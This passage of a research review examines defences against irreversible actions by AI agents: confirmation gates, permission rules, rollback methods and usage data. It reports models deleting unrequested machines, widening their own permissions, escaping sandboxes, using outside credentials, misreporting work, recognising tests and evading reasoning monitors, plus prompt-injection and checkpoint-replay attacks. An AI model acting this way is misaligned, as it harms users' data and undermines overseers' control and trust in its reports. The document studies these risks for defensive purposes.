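| Before any action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| According to the reversibility gate | 29 | 1,904 |
| According to the same gate, with web visits treated as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The reversibility gate covered all 29 attack actions, 11 more than the simple read/write rule. All 11 depended on how Waghmare and Sufi modelled web visits. An agent that has read a private file can leak it by opening a web address that contains the text, so their gate treats a web visit as irreversible once the agent has read any data, unless the operator has approved the site in advance. When they treated web visits as ordinary reading, the gate's advantage disappeared.

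The gate produced nine more prompts than the read/write rule in the ordinary runs, so it didn't save any attention. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a prompt.

The replay is also indirect evidence about accidents because it uses attacks in place of mistakes. An attacker who wants to steal data takes different actions from an agent that deletes the wrong folder. No real user made any decisions in the replay, so "covered" means only that the action would have triggered a confirmation request. If reviewers had caught these actions at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they would have stopped about four of the 29.

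### Can a few well-placed gates work?

There is a strong case that confirmation becomes a formality when users are prompted frequently, command by command. Reviewers miss most of the dangerous commands, and many users eventually stop looking. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 of the 290 reports involved users who had let the agent approve its own actions, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

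One argument for requesting confirmation only at a few well-chosen points is that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans arrive less often than shell commands and are easier to understand. But users may reject a plan because they dislike the design, so the 39% doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step in it.

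Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested the timing of confirmations with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Confirming at a few intermediate points, rather than only at the end, cut the average completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it. By catching errors early, occasional checks can save more time than they take. But participants could redo the work, so the study doesn't show that checks stop irreversible actions.

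Operators can free up time for such checks by running routine work in a sandbox. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Anthropic reported that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

But fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

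The people with rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they usually said yes. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group. The experiment shows that "ask" is a much weaker safeguard than "never", but it doesn't refute the argument about fatigue, because 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

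Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. People caught 13.6% of dangerous commands in one experiment, but they were clicking through prompts while writing code, which is different from studying one planned change. Few experiments have tested that kind of deliberate review, so the case for asking for confirmation at well-chosen points is plausible but unproven.

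Asking for confirmation is probably most useful for a dangerous action that an agent occasionally needs to take, such as deleting a customer's account. The reviewer should see the customer's name and what the deletion would remove, and the approval should lapse if either changes. If an agent never needs to delete the whole customer database, the operator should remove that permission instead of relying on a reviewer to refuse the request.

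## How well does rollback work after a mistake?

Rollback works well for files and databases if a good copy survives and nobody has built on the mistake. It does little for messages and payments that have already been sent, and it can do new damage by erasing later work or making an agent pay someone twice. Few researchers have measured how often it succeeds.

### Restoring a snapshot

A snapshot is a saved copy of something as it was at one moment. As with the database tool described earlier, software makes the copy before the agent changes anything and restores it if somebody notices a mistake.

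*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a working rollback system called Chronicle. It saves a file's full contents before an agent overwrites or deletes it, and the agent can't alter the saved copies. A user can restore a file with a single command. By default, Chronicle limits the copies by number (100) and by age (30 days). If it discards a copy as soon as either limit is reached, each copy would last only two days when an agent overwrites 50 files a day.

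Fokou acknowledges that Chronicle can't take back a sent email or a request to another company's service. In the published tests, the wider Parallax system blocked 277 of 280 simulated attacks, but these results don't show how often Chronicle could repair the damage from an action that got through.

### Running compensating actions in reverse

A snapshot is no use when a job involves several companies, because a customer can't restore a hotel's database to cancel a booking. The saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem published in 1987, instead pairs each step (T) with a compensating action (C) that offsets it. If T4 fails after T1, T2 and T3 have succeeded, the software runs C3, then C2, then C1, because later steps often depend on earlier ones.

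Suppose an agent is organising an event for a company's customers:

| Step | Action | Compensation | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve a hall | Cancel the reservation | Nothing |
| 2 | Pay a caterer an $800 deposit | Request a refund | A $50 cancellation fee |
| 3 | Email invitations to 200 customers | No inverse exists, so the agent sends a correction | Customers have read the invitation, and some have bought train tickets |
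| 4 | Book hotel rooms for the speakers | None needed, because this step failed | Nothing |

The hotel is full, so the agent sends the correction, gets the refund and cancels the hall. Every compensation works, but the company has still lost $50 and some customers have train tickets they can't use. If the agent had booked the hotel before sending the invitations, no customer would have been affected. Compensation can also fail, for example if the caterer refuses the refund, and then a person has to take over.

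A saga usually starts its compensations when a step reports an error. This is a serious limitation because a mistaken action can still report success, as the deletion at PocketOS did. Something else then has to detect the mistake.

The system in *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) keeps a permanent record of completed steps and uses separate agents to check the work. Chang and Geng compared it with four language models on planning problems. In one, friends are driving to a wedding when an accident at 1:00 pm triples travel times near the airport. DeepSeek R1's revised plan had one of them, Pat, leave for the airport just after 1:00, although Pat had already arrived there at 12:40. A record of completed steps should prevent this kind of error. But Chang and Geng compared plans, not real bookings, and they didn't measure how often compensation (reversing the effects of completed steps) succeeded.

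Kang and colleagues tested a simplified saga in the simulated customer-service jobs described earlier. The saga raised the average task score in seven of 18 combinations of model and company and lowered it in the other 11. The two models that generally scored highest without the saga scored lower with it at all three companies. The scores don't show whether the compensations repaired anything.

### An undo agent for cloud systems

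The best measured results come from Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, a group of agents that repair faults in cloud software. Each repair works like this:

1. The software records the state of the system and gives it a severity score, a weighted total of active alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines.
2. A repair agent runs up to 20 commands. No other agent may change anything during this time.
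3. The software calculates the severity score again.
4. If the score is the same or lower, the changes stay. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the most recent.

Chen and colleagues prove that no repair can leave the severity above its starting value if every undo is exact. In one of their examples, a bad repair raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. To help keep undos exact, their system refuses actions that have no undo and moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them.

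The proof covers the state of the system after each repair, not during it. Customers of a live system would still have suffered while the severity was at 30. The undo also depends on the score, so if a repair corrupted customer records without setting off an alert, the software would keep the change.

The researchers tested the system on 13 simulated faults using GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

| Version | Faults repaired | Average time |
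|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 (15.4%) | 73 seconds |
| Repeated attempts, no undo | 3 (23.1%) | 1,222 seconds |
| Repeated attempts, with undo | 9 (69.2%) | 812 seconds |

Repeated attempts helped very little unless the agent could first undo the failed ones, probably because each failed repair made things worse. Thirteen faults is a small sample, but the difference is large. On another set of 18 faults, the system repaired nine. It had an unrealistic advantage in eight problems, where restarting the affected part cleared the simulated fault, because many real faults would come back after a restart.

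The undo agent works through the list of commands without making any decisions. That is probably wise, because agents are often poor at recovering from mistakes on their own. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, reports one average recovery rate below 1%. It also found that general-purpose agents recovered better than agents specially trained in computer use, but even the most capable models didn't recover completely.

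### Restoring the agent's memory but not the world

Many agent programs, including Claude Code, Cursor and LangGraph, let a user return an agent to an earlier checkpoint. This restores the agent's context but not the world, so the two can come apart:

| | The world goes back | The world stays as it is |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent's memory goes back** | The agent can start again cleanly, but it may repeat the mistake | The agent may repeat actions that have already taken effect |
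| **The agent's memory stays** | The agent can try something different | The agent has a record of the mistake, but the damage remains |

The top-right combination is the dangerous one. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show how it can cause a double payment:

1. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500, and the program saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent creates a reference number and sends the payment.
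3. The agent asks Bob's receipt service for confirmation, and a faulty reply crashes it.
4. The program restores the checkpoint, so the agent's context no longer includes the payment.
5. The agent creates a *new* reference number and pays Bob another $500.

Banks use reference numbers to prevent duplicate payments. If a request arrives twice with the same number, the bank pays only once. But this protection depends on the retry being identical to the original, and a language model writes the request again from scratch. In a test with a simulated bank, Zheng and colleagues got a duplicate payment in all ten trials with a restored checkpoint and in none of the ten without one.

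They also collected user reports of repeated or leftover effects in 12 agent frameworks, including duplicate emails and charges. Some of these reports involve ordinary retries or programs that ran twice, so they don't all have the same cause.

An attacker could trigger the problem on purpose. Bob could crash the agent after every payment and collect $500 each time. An employee with a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data could also restore the agent to the moment before it used the approval and have it delete another customer's data. Reusing the approval worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

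Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible calls outside the checkpoint. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the log. If the agent tried to make the same payment under a new reference number, it would get the original receipt and no money would move. If it tried to pay somebody else, the software would block the call until someone confirmed that the task was new. They haven't built this system yet, and the second model could misjudge a call. For simple payments, an ordinary program that derives the reference number from the invoice may be enough, because every retry would then have the same number. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) takes a more formal approach. It sets rules for what should happen when an agent resumes, tests five frameworks against them and supplies a repair.

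Agents can also do harm when they try to recover from an error without a checkpoint. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents that write short programs to make several changes at once. Sometimes a program failed after some of its changes had taken effect, and the agent rewrote it and carried on. In 30 of the 143 such cases with a clear outcome, the recovery caused harm that remained at the end of the run. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, they estimate the rate at 24.6%.

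Two-thirds of the harmful recoveries duplicated something. The rest deleted a user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A simple check for repeated calls caught 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all the harm.

Restoring the environment while keeping some memory of the failure seems more promising. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and environment together but keeps information from earlier attempts so the agent can avoid repeating them. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes a similar method and includes two failed runs, which it links to problems with the choice of restore point and the lessons the agent drew. Both methods need an environment that the software can restore, so neither would work for Bob's bank.

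### When the undo causes damage

Waghmare and Sufi tested whether common undo methods restore what they should. In their file experiments, an agent edited a text file, and sometimes a colleague edited it afterwards. The researchers compared three ways to undo the agent's edit. The first restored the whole saved file. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third was a three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version to remove only the agent's changes.

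| What the colleague did | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Undid the edit | Undid the edit | Undid the edit |
| Edited a different paragraph | Erased the colleague's work | Left the file alone | Removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's |
| Edited the same line | Erased the colleague's work | Left the file alone | Left the file alone |

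The results were the same for all four versions of the test file. Restoring the whole file, the simplest method, destroyed the colleague's work whenever there was any. Leaving the file alone doesn't fix the mistake, but a person can still fix it without losing anything.

Git has a documented undo called a soft reset, which worked after an ordinary commit (a saved set of changes). When the agent had committed during a pending merge, however, the soft reset restored the files but not the markers showing that a merge was in progress. A programmer who continued from there could record the merge as an ordinary change. In another test, a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, so the command to undo the latest commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's mistake in place. The colleague's file was still on disk.

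The results for SQLite, a small database program, show that an undo can restore the old state and still lose data. An agent created a table, a later user added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table. The database then matched its original state exactly, but the user's row was gone. A safer undo for a changed record saved the old value and wrote it back only if nobody had altered that record since. This worked in both tests without disturbing later changes to other records.

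Even closing a browser tab can be irreversible, depending on the page and the browser. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich text editor was lost in all three. When the page had saved every change on the computer, the text came back in all three browsers.

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to look for weak points, so the results don't show how often rollback fails in ordinary work. They also had people's changes arrive one at a time, but in a busy office somebody may edit the file while it is being restored.

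### What rollback needs

Rollback can reliably limit a loss only if four conditions hold:

- A complete copy exists somewhere the agent can't change or delete it.
- Somebody detects the mistake before the copy expires.
- The people responsible have tested the recovery procedure, including on data that changed after the mistake.
- Nobody outside the system has received or acted on the result.

Rollback fully succeeds only if four conditions hold at once, so moderate weaknesses compound. Suppose, with invented figures, that the backup survives 95% of mistakes, somebody detects 90% in time, the restore procedure works 90% of the time, and 80% of mistakes have no outside effects. If these chances are independent, it fully succeeds in about 62% of cases (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8). Perfect backups would raise this only to 65%, while holding back every outside effect until someone has checked the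 work would raise it to 77%.

The chances probably aren't independent for the largest mistakes. The wider a mistake spreads, the more likely somebody outside has already acted on it, and the more systems people have to restore at once.

Researchers have paid little attention to rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep memory and other state between tasks. Only 27 (6%) provide any rollback mechanism, while 269 deal with retrieving stored information. None of the 435 reports how often recovery succeeds after state is corrupted or what resources it requires.

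Some of the 27 restore a fact in the agent's own memory, some compensate for a half-finished job, and some try to reverse an effect on the outside world. Ding and colleagues think the total almost certainly overstates how many can reverse outside effects, which is the ability that matters most for irreversible actions. Their survey covers research, so commercial products may do better or worse. The share has risen from zero before 2025 to 9.5% among works from 2026.

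### Does a reliable undo encourage riskier use?

Operators may respond to good rollback by giving agents more freedom, which could cancel out its benefit. If rollback reverses 90% of the damage from each mistake, the average loss per mistake falls to a tenth, ignoring the cost of recovery. An operator who then allows ten times as many risky actions has the same total loss as before. With recovery costs included, it would take fewer risky actions to reach that loss.

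Some evidence suggests that rollback makes agents bolder. Chen and colleagues say an advantage of their system is that it can attempt ambitious repairs, since failed ones will be undone. It tried again at least once in more than 80% of the 13 problems, and at least five times in more than 30%. Retrying was clearly worthwhile in a test environment, but on a live system, each failed attempt could disrupt customers before the undo finished.

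Systems can also be designed to ask for less human checking when rollback is available. In their replay of recorded agent runs, Waghmare and Sufi tested a policy that skipped confirmation before adding text to a private file if the software had saved a copy first. This removed 15 confirmation requests, 14 of them in runs where an attacker had planted instructions. The change looks harmless here because all 15 files could be restored in the simulation and the policy still required confirmation for every attack action they had identified. It would be riskier if the saved copies were incomplete.

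Neither study observed people before and after they got a reliable undo, so it is unclear how much more risk operators would take. They can avoid most of this extra risk by relaxing checks only for actions that a tested rollback covers. For example, a good snapshot of the customer database is a reason to let an agent edit the records with fewer confirmations, but not to let it email the customers.

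## Is the spread of AI agents weakening these defences?

The spread of AI agents is partly weakening these defences. Experienced users approve fewer of an agent's actions one by one and rely more on interrupting it when something goes wrong. Interrupting works when damage builds up slowly, but it can't stop a single fast, irreversible action. However, the newest models take fewer destructive actions in tests than models from mid-2026 did, and some tools now have safer defaults. There is little public evidence on whether agents' permissions are getting broader or whether their operators keep good backups.

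### How much freedom do agents have?

The best public data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study from February. Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that agents had made through its public API, which other companies use to build Claude models into their own software. A Claude model then read each call, along with the conversation before it, and classified it:

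- 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a rule requiring human approval.
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's example is an email to a customer.

All three figures are Claude's judgements. Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the underlying conversations, for privacy reasons, so they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share of calls with a person involved is probably below 73%. The figure for safeguards could be too low, because Claude had no access to checks inside customers' own systems.

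People were less involved in harder tasks. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 4.8 for risk, retrieving patients' medical records 4.4, and installing fixes on live web applications 3.6. Trading cryptocurrency scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. Few groups scored high on both, and Anthropic thinks many of the riskiest were security tests rather than real work. But the study left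 out any type of action that only a few customers' agents performed, so a rare but very dangerous use wouldn't have shown up.

### What the 0.8% figure leaves out

In this sample, 0.8% is about 8,000 calls. If one irreversible action in a thousand is a mistake, the sample contains about eight mistakes that nobody can undo. Agents make far more than a million calls in total, so even a very low error rate produces many such mistakes. The error rates and the two larger totals below are invented:

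| Tool calls | Irreversible calls, at 0.8% | Mistakes if 1 in 100 is wrong | If 1 in 1,000 is wrong | If 1 in 100,000 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 998,481 (the sample) | 8,000 | 80 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 1 billion | 8 million | 80,000 | 8,000 | 80 |
| 1 trillion | 8 billion | 80 million | 8 million | 80,000 |

The share of *jobs* that include an irreversible action is also much higher than 0.8%, because one job can take hundreds of calls. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, a job with 50 calls would have a 33% chance of including at least one, and a job with 200 calls an 80% chance. In practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many long jobs include none.

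The most important omission is how much damage each action could do. A mistyped email and a wiped database each count as one irreversible call. Suppose 7,990 of the 8,000 calls are emails that would cost $10 each if wrong, and the other ten could each destroy a database worth $5 million. With one mistake per thousand calls, the expected loss is about $80 from the emails and $50,000 from the databases. Removing the agents' access to those ten databases would eliminate over 99% of the expected loss, but the irreversible share of calls would still round to 0.8%.

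The estimate is also sensitive to small classification errors. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.5% of the reversible calls as irreversible, those errors would account for about 5,000 of the 8,000. If it missed half of the truly irreversible calls, the real number would be much higher. The estimate also depends on the definition of "irreversible", since Zhai and colleagues would call many of the emails compensable.

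Anthropic also couldn't link API calls into complete sessions, so it couldn't study their combined effects. An agent might delete an old database backup, then overwrite the live database an hour later. Each call could look recoverable to someone who assumed the other copy still existed, but together they destroy the data.

Finally, the data cover only Anthropic's models from late 2025 to early 2026. Anthropic has since published data on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. According to those data, coding agents are now active in over twice as large a share of GitHub projects as in late 2025. There doesn't seem to be a newer estimate of the irreversible share.

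### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent, so that part of the study shows more clearly how people supervise agents. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user turned this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions.

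Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that users still oversee the agent but have changed how they do it. A new user who approves every action rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when necessary.

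This reading is plausible, but the study compares people with different amounts of experience. Those who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users and may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

Users most often interrupted to give the agent missing technical information or correct it, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Some of the corrections may have prevented serious damage, but the interruption rate doesn't show how many did.

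Interrupting an agent shortens t, the time until something stops the damage. If an agent is wrongly deleting 100 customer records a minute, a user who stops it after three minutes limits the loss to 300 records. But if the agent deletes the whole database in one call, as happened at PocketOS, the damage is done before anyone can interrupt it. Replacing approval with interruption therefore weakens protection against the mistakes that are hardest to undo.

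The loss is smaller than it may seem, because approval was already a weak defence, as the experiment with paid testers showed.

The agent can also stop itself to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This is potentially more useful than an interruption because the agent can ask before it acts, but an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. Only 11% of Claude Code's stops were to get approval or confirmation for an action, while 35% were to offer a choice between approaches.

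The longest unattended runs got longer between October 2025 and January 2026, when the length of a turn at the 99.9th percentile (longer than all but one turn in a thousand) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled. Very long runs were still rare, and the median turn remained around 45 seconds.

Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean worse oversight. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so staff may have had less to correct.

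Claude Code now starts in auto mode, so many users who would have approved everything automatically in 2025 have an automated reviewer. The defence is probably stronger for them than before.

### Do newer models do less damage?

The system cards (safety reports on new models) that developers published in 2026 suggest that destructive behaviour got worse before it got better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. When Sol couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost.

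OpenAI also tested whether its models would overwrite changes a user had made to a project. It reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for avoiding this and Sol scored 0.83. Both scored 0.44 for completing the task correctly without overwriting anything. OpenAI had given earlier models extra prompts urging caution but trained GPT-5.6 to work without them, which may explain some of the difference.

The next flagship, Astra, did better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test based on 54,218 past tasks in which OpenAI staff had used its coding agent, Codex. Researchers kept each conversation the same up to the final turn and had both Sol and Astra produce that turn. Another model simulated the tools' responses, and a monitor graded the results, in particular for actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without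 permission.

The monitor flagged 73 of Sol's turns at this level or above (0.135%) and 34 of Astra's (0.063%). This difference is too large to be due to sampling error. Even at Astra's rate, a company whose agents finished 100,000 similar turns a day would get about 63 serious flags a day, though not all of them would involve irreversible actions.

OpenAI also tested the models in realistic office software with deliberately confusing instructions and permissions. It ran the tests with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default, a set of written instructions about when the model must ask the user first.

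| Unintended outcome | Sol, without the policy | Sol, with it | Astra, without the policy | Astra, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| All types of unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

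Astra took no destructive actions in these tests. Its remaining errors were mostly unauthorised transactions and data leaks, which are often harder to undo than a deleted file because someone else already has the money or information. The tests were intentionally difficult, so their error rates don't apply to ordinary use.

Good test results are also less reassuring if a model can tell it is being tested. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When the researchers excluded tasks where either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That is some evidence of a real improvement, but a model could recognise a test without writing it down. Apollo Research also tested Astra and found low rates of misbehaviour, but considered this weak evidence about the model because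 the rates of test awareness were high and the testing period was short. The newsletter Transformer raised a similar concern.

Awareness of a test doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often think about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the comparison between Sol and Astra is probably still informative.

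Progress since then has been uneven. *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the model's release in September after internal tests found that it acted without permission and didn't accurately report what it had done. The GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. But the GPT-6.2 models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports, which could make mistakes harder to discover.

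Anthropic's system cards show a broadly similar pattern. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took substantially fewer reckless and destructive actions than Opus 4.7, but that Mythos 5, a more capable model, still sometimes took such actions in pursuit of a user's goals.

Later models seem less likely to use access they shouldn't have. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most of the tasks were impossible without escaping it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so part of this decline may not carry over to real work.

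### What wider use does to each defence

Permission scoping is harder to maintain when agents take on jobs that need more access. An agent that fixes code in one project may need only that project's files, while one that handles customer complaints may need customer records, the payment system and an email account. Permissions can also grow during a job. In Claude Code, 12% of the agent's stops were to ask for missing credentials or access, and a user in a hurry may well grant more access than the task requires.

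Agents sometimes widen permissions themselves. In one of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a user asked Astra to set up an automated helper that would check every hour for failing code tests and fix them. Astra removed two defences by giving the helper every available action in the connected chat, code and task-tracking systems and turning off approval for individual actions. Although OpenAI found fewer serious problems overall with Astra than with Sol, its monitor flagged Astra more often for searching for credentials.

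Sandboxes failed too in July 2026, when AI models under test escaped them and gained access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests.

These examples show weak permissions, but they don't establish whether permissions are getting weaker. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has surveyed organisations about their AI agents, but the surveys were commissioned by security vendors, who may benefit from alarming results. A better test would be to follow the same companies over time and compare what each agent could access with what its tasks required.

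Designing actions to be reversible helps less as agents deal with more outsiders. Software engineering made up nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's study, and programmers usually have version control, which makes many of their mistakes easy to undo. Sales, customer service and finance involve more messages and payments, which are harder to undo. Suppose 0.2% of calls in software work and 1.4% of all other calls are irreversible. If each group made up half of all calls, the average would be 0.8%. If software's share fell to a fifth, the average would rise to 1.16%, even if no agent behaved differently.

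Some toolmakers have responded to accidents by making deletions easier to undo, as Railway did after the PocketOS deletion. These changes protect every customer, including those who have never thought about the risk. But they can't undo a sent email, so they help least in the areas where agents are likely to spread next.

Many experienced users have turned off confirmation for individual actions, while developers have added automated reviewers and instructions to ask before risky actions. OpenAI's confirmation policy cut Sol's overall rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%. But the policy is a written instruction, so the model can fail to follow it, as with any other limit in a prompt.

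An agent may also misjudge whether it has received permission. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where it could act outside the permitted scope. Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning identified the messages as automated. A gate enforced outside the model would have blocked the action until the user actually approved it.

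Longer unattended runs make rollback harder mainly because more work builds on each mistake. A backup kept for 30 days is unlikely to expire before anyone checks a 45-minute run. But if the agent changes a customer record in the first minute and bases hundreds of later decisions on it, restoring the record doesn't undo those decisions. Continuous agents, such as the "dots" that OpenAI introduced in September and describes as always-on, make this worse because their work may have no natural stopping point for someone to check it.

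Rollback also requires someone to know that something is wrong. OpenAI describes an agent that disabled security alerts after a user told it not to send Slack messages, because it interpreted the instruction as covering monitoring notifications too. In tests designed to provoke failures, OpenAI also found cases where a model invented replacement records without telling the user. A company that received such records might let a good backup expire because nothing seemed to be missing.

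Developers are adding monitoring partly to address this. OpenAI built a system for long runs that follows the agent's whole sequence of actions, pauses the session if the agent seems to be crossing a boundary, and alerts the user. Monitoring the whole sequence can reveal a pattern that no single approval request would show. But the monitor still has to step in before an irreversible call takes effect, because afterwards it can only stop later actions.

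### Erosion or a different kind of oversight?

Oversight is both weakening and changing in kind, but the evidence for the change in kind is stronger. In coding, people are moving from approving individual actions to supervising whole runs, with more help from automated reviewers. This may be an improvement for reversible work, because an experienced user who watches for trouble and has a good version history can correct most mistakes.

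The defences are weakened most clearly when an agent runs unattended and can take irreversible actions that neither a person nor a second model checks first. Anthropic's study shows that some agents appear to work without safeguards, but it doesn't show how often those agents take irreversible actions. If irreversible calls were as likely as any others to have a person involved, about 2,200 of the 8,000 irreversible calls in the sample would have had nobody involved. The real number could be much lower if companies supervise these calls more closely, or higher if the calls are concentrated in automated work such as sending reminders.

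Anthropic argues that rules shouldn't require people to approve every action, and that what matters is whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. This makes sense for most actions, but it is less convincing for one that could destroy a hospital's only patient records, because intervening afterwards would not bring them back. Such an action needs to be blocked or carefully reviewed before it runs, even if the agent does everything else without approval.

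Automated reviewers could provide much of that protection, but only if they can recognise dangerous behaviour. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs, and that Astra could sometimes evade monitors when researchers told it to try. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. This is a bigger problem for deliberate sabotage than for accidents, since OpenAI's tests suggest that many highly destructive actions would be obvious even without the reasoning.

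Growth in use can also cancel out improvements in the models. Astra received roughly half as many serious flags per task as Sol, so doubling the number of tasks would bring the total number of flags almost back to Sol's level. If use grew tenfold, developers and operators would have to cut the rate of irrecoverable mistakes per task by 90% to keep the total constant.
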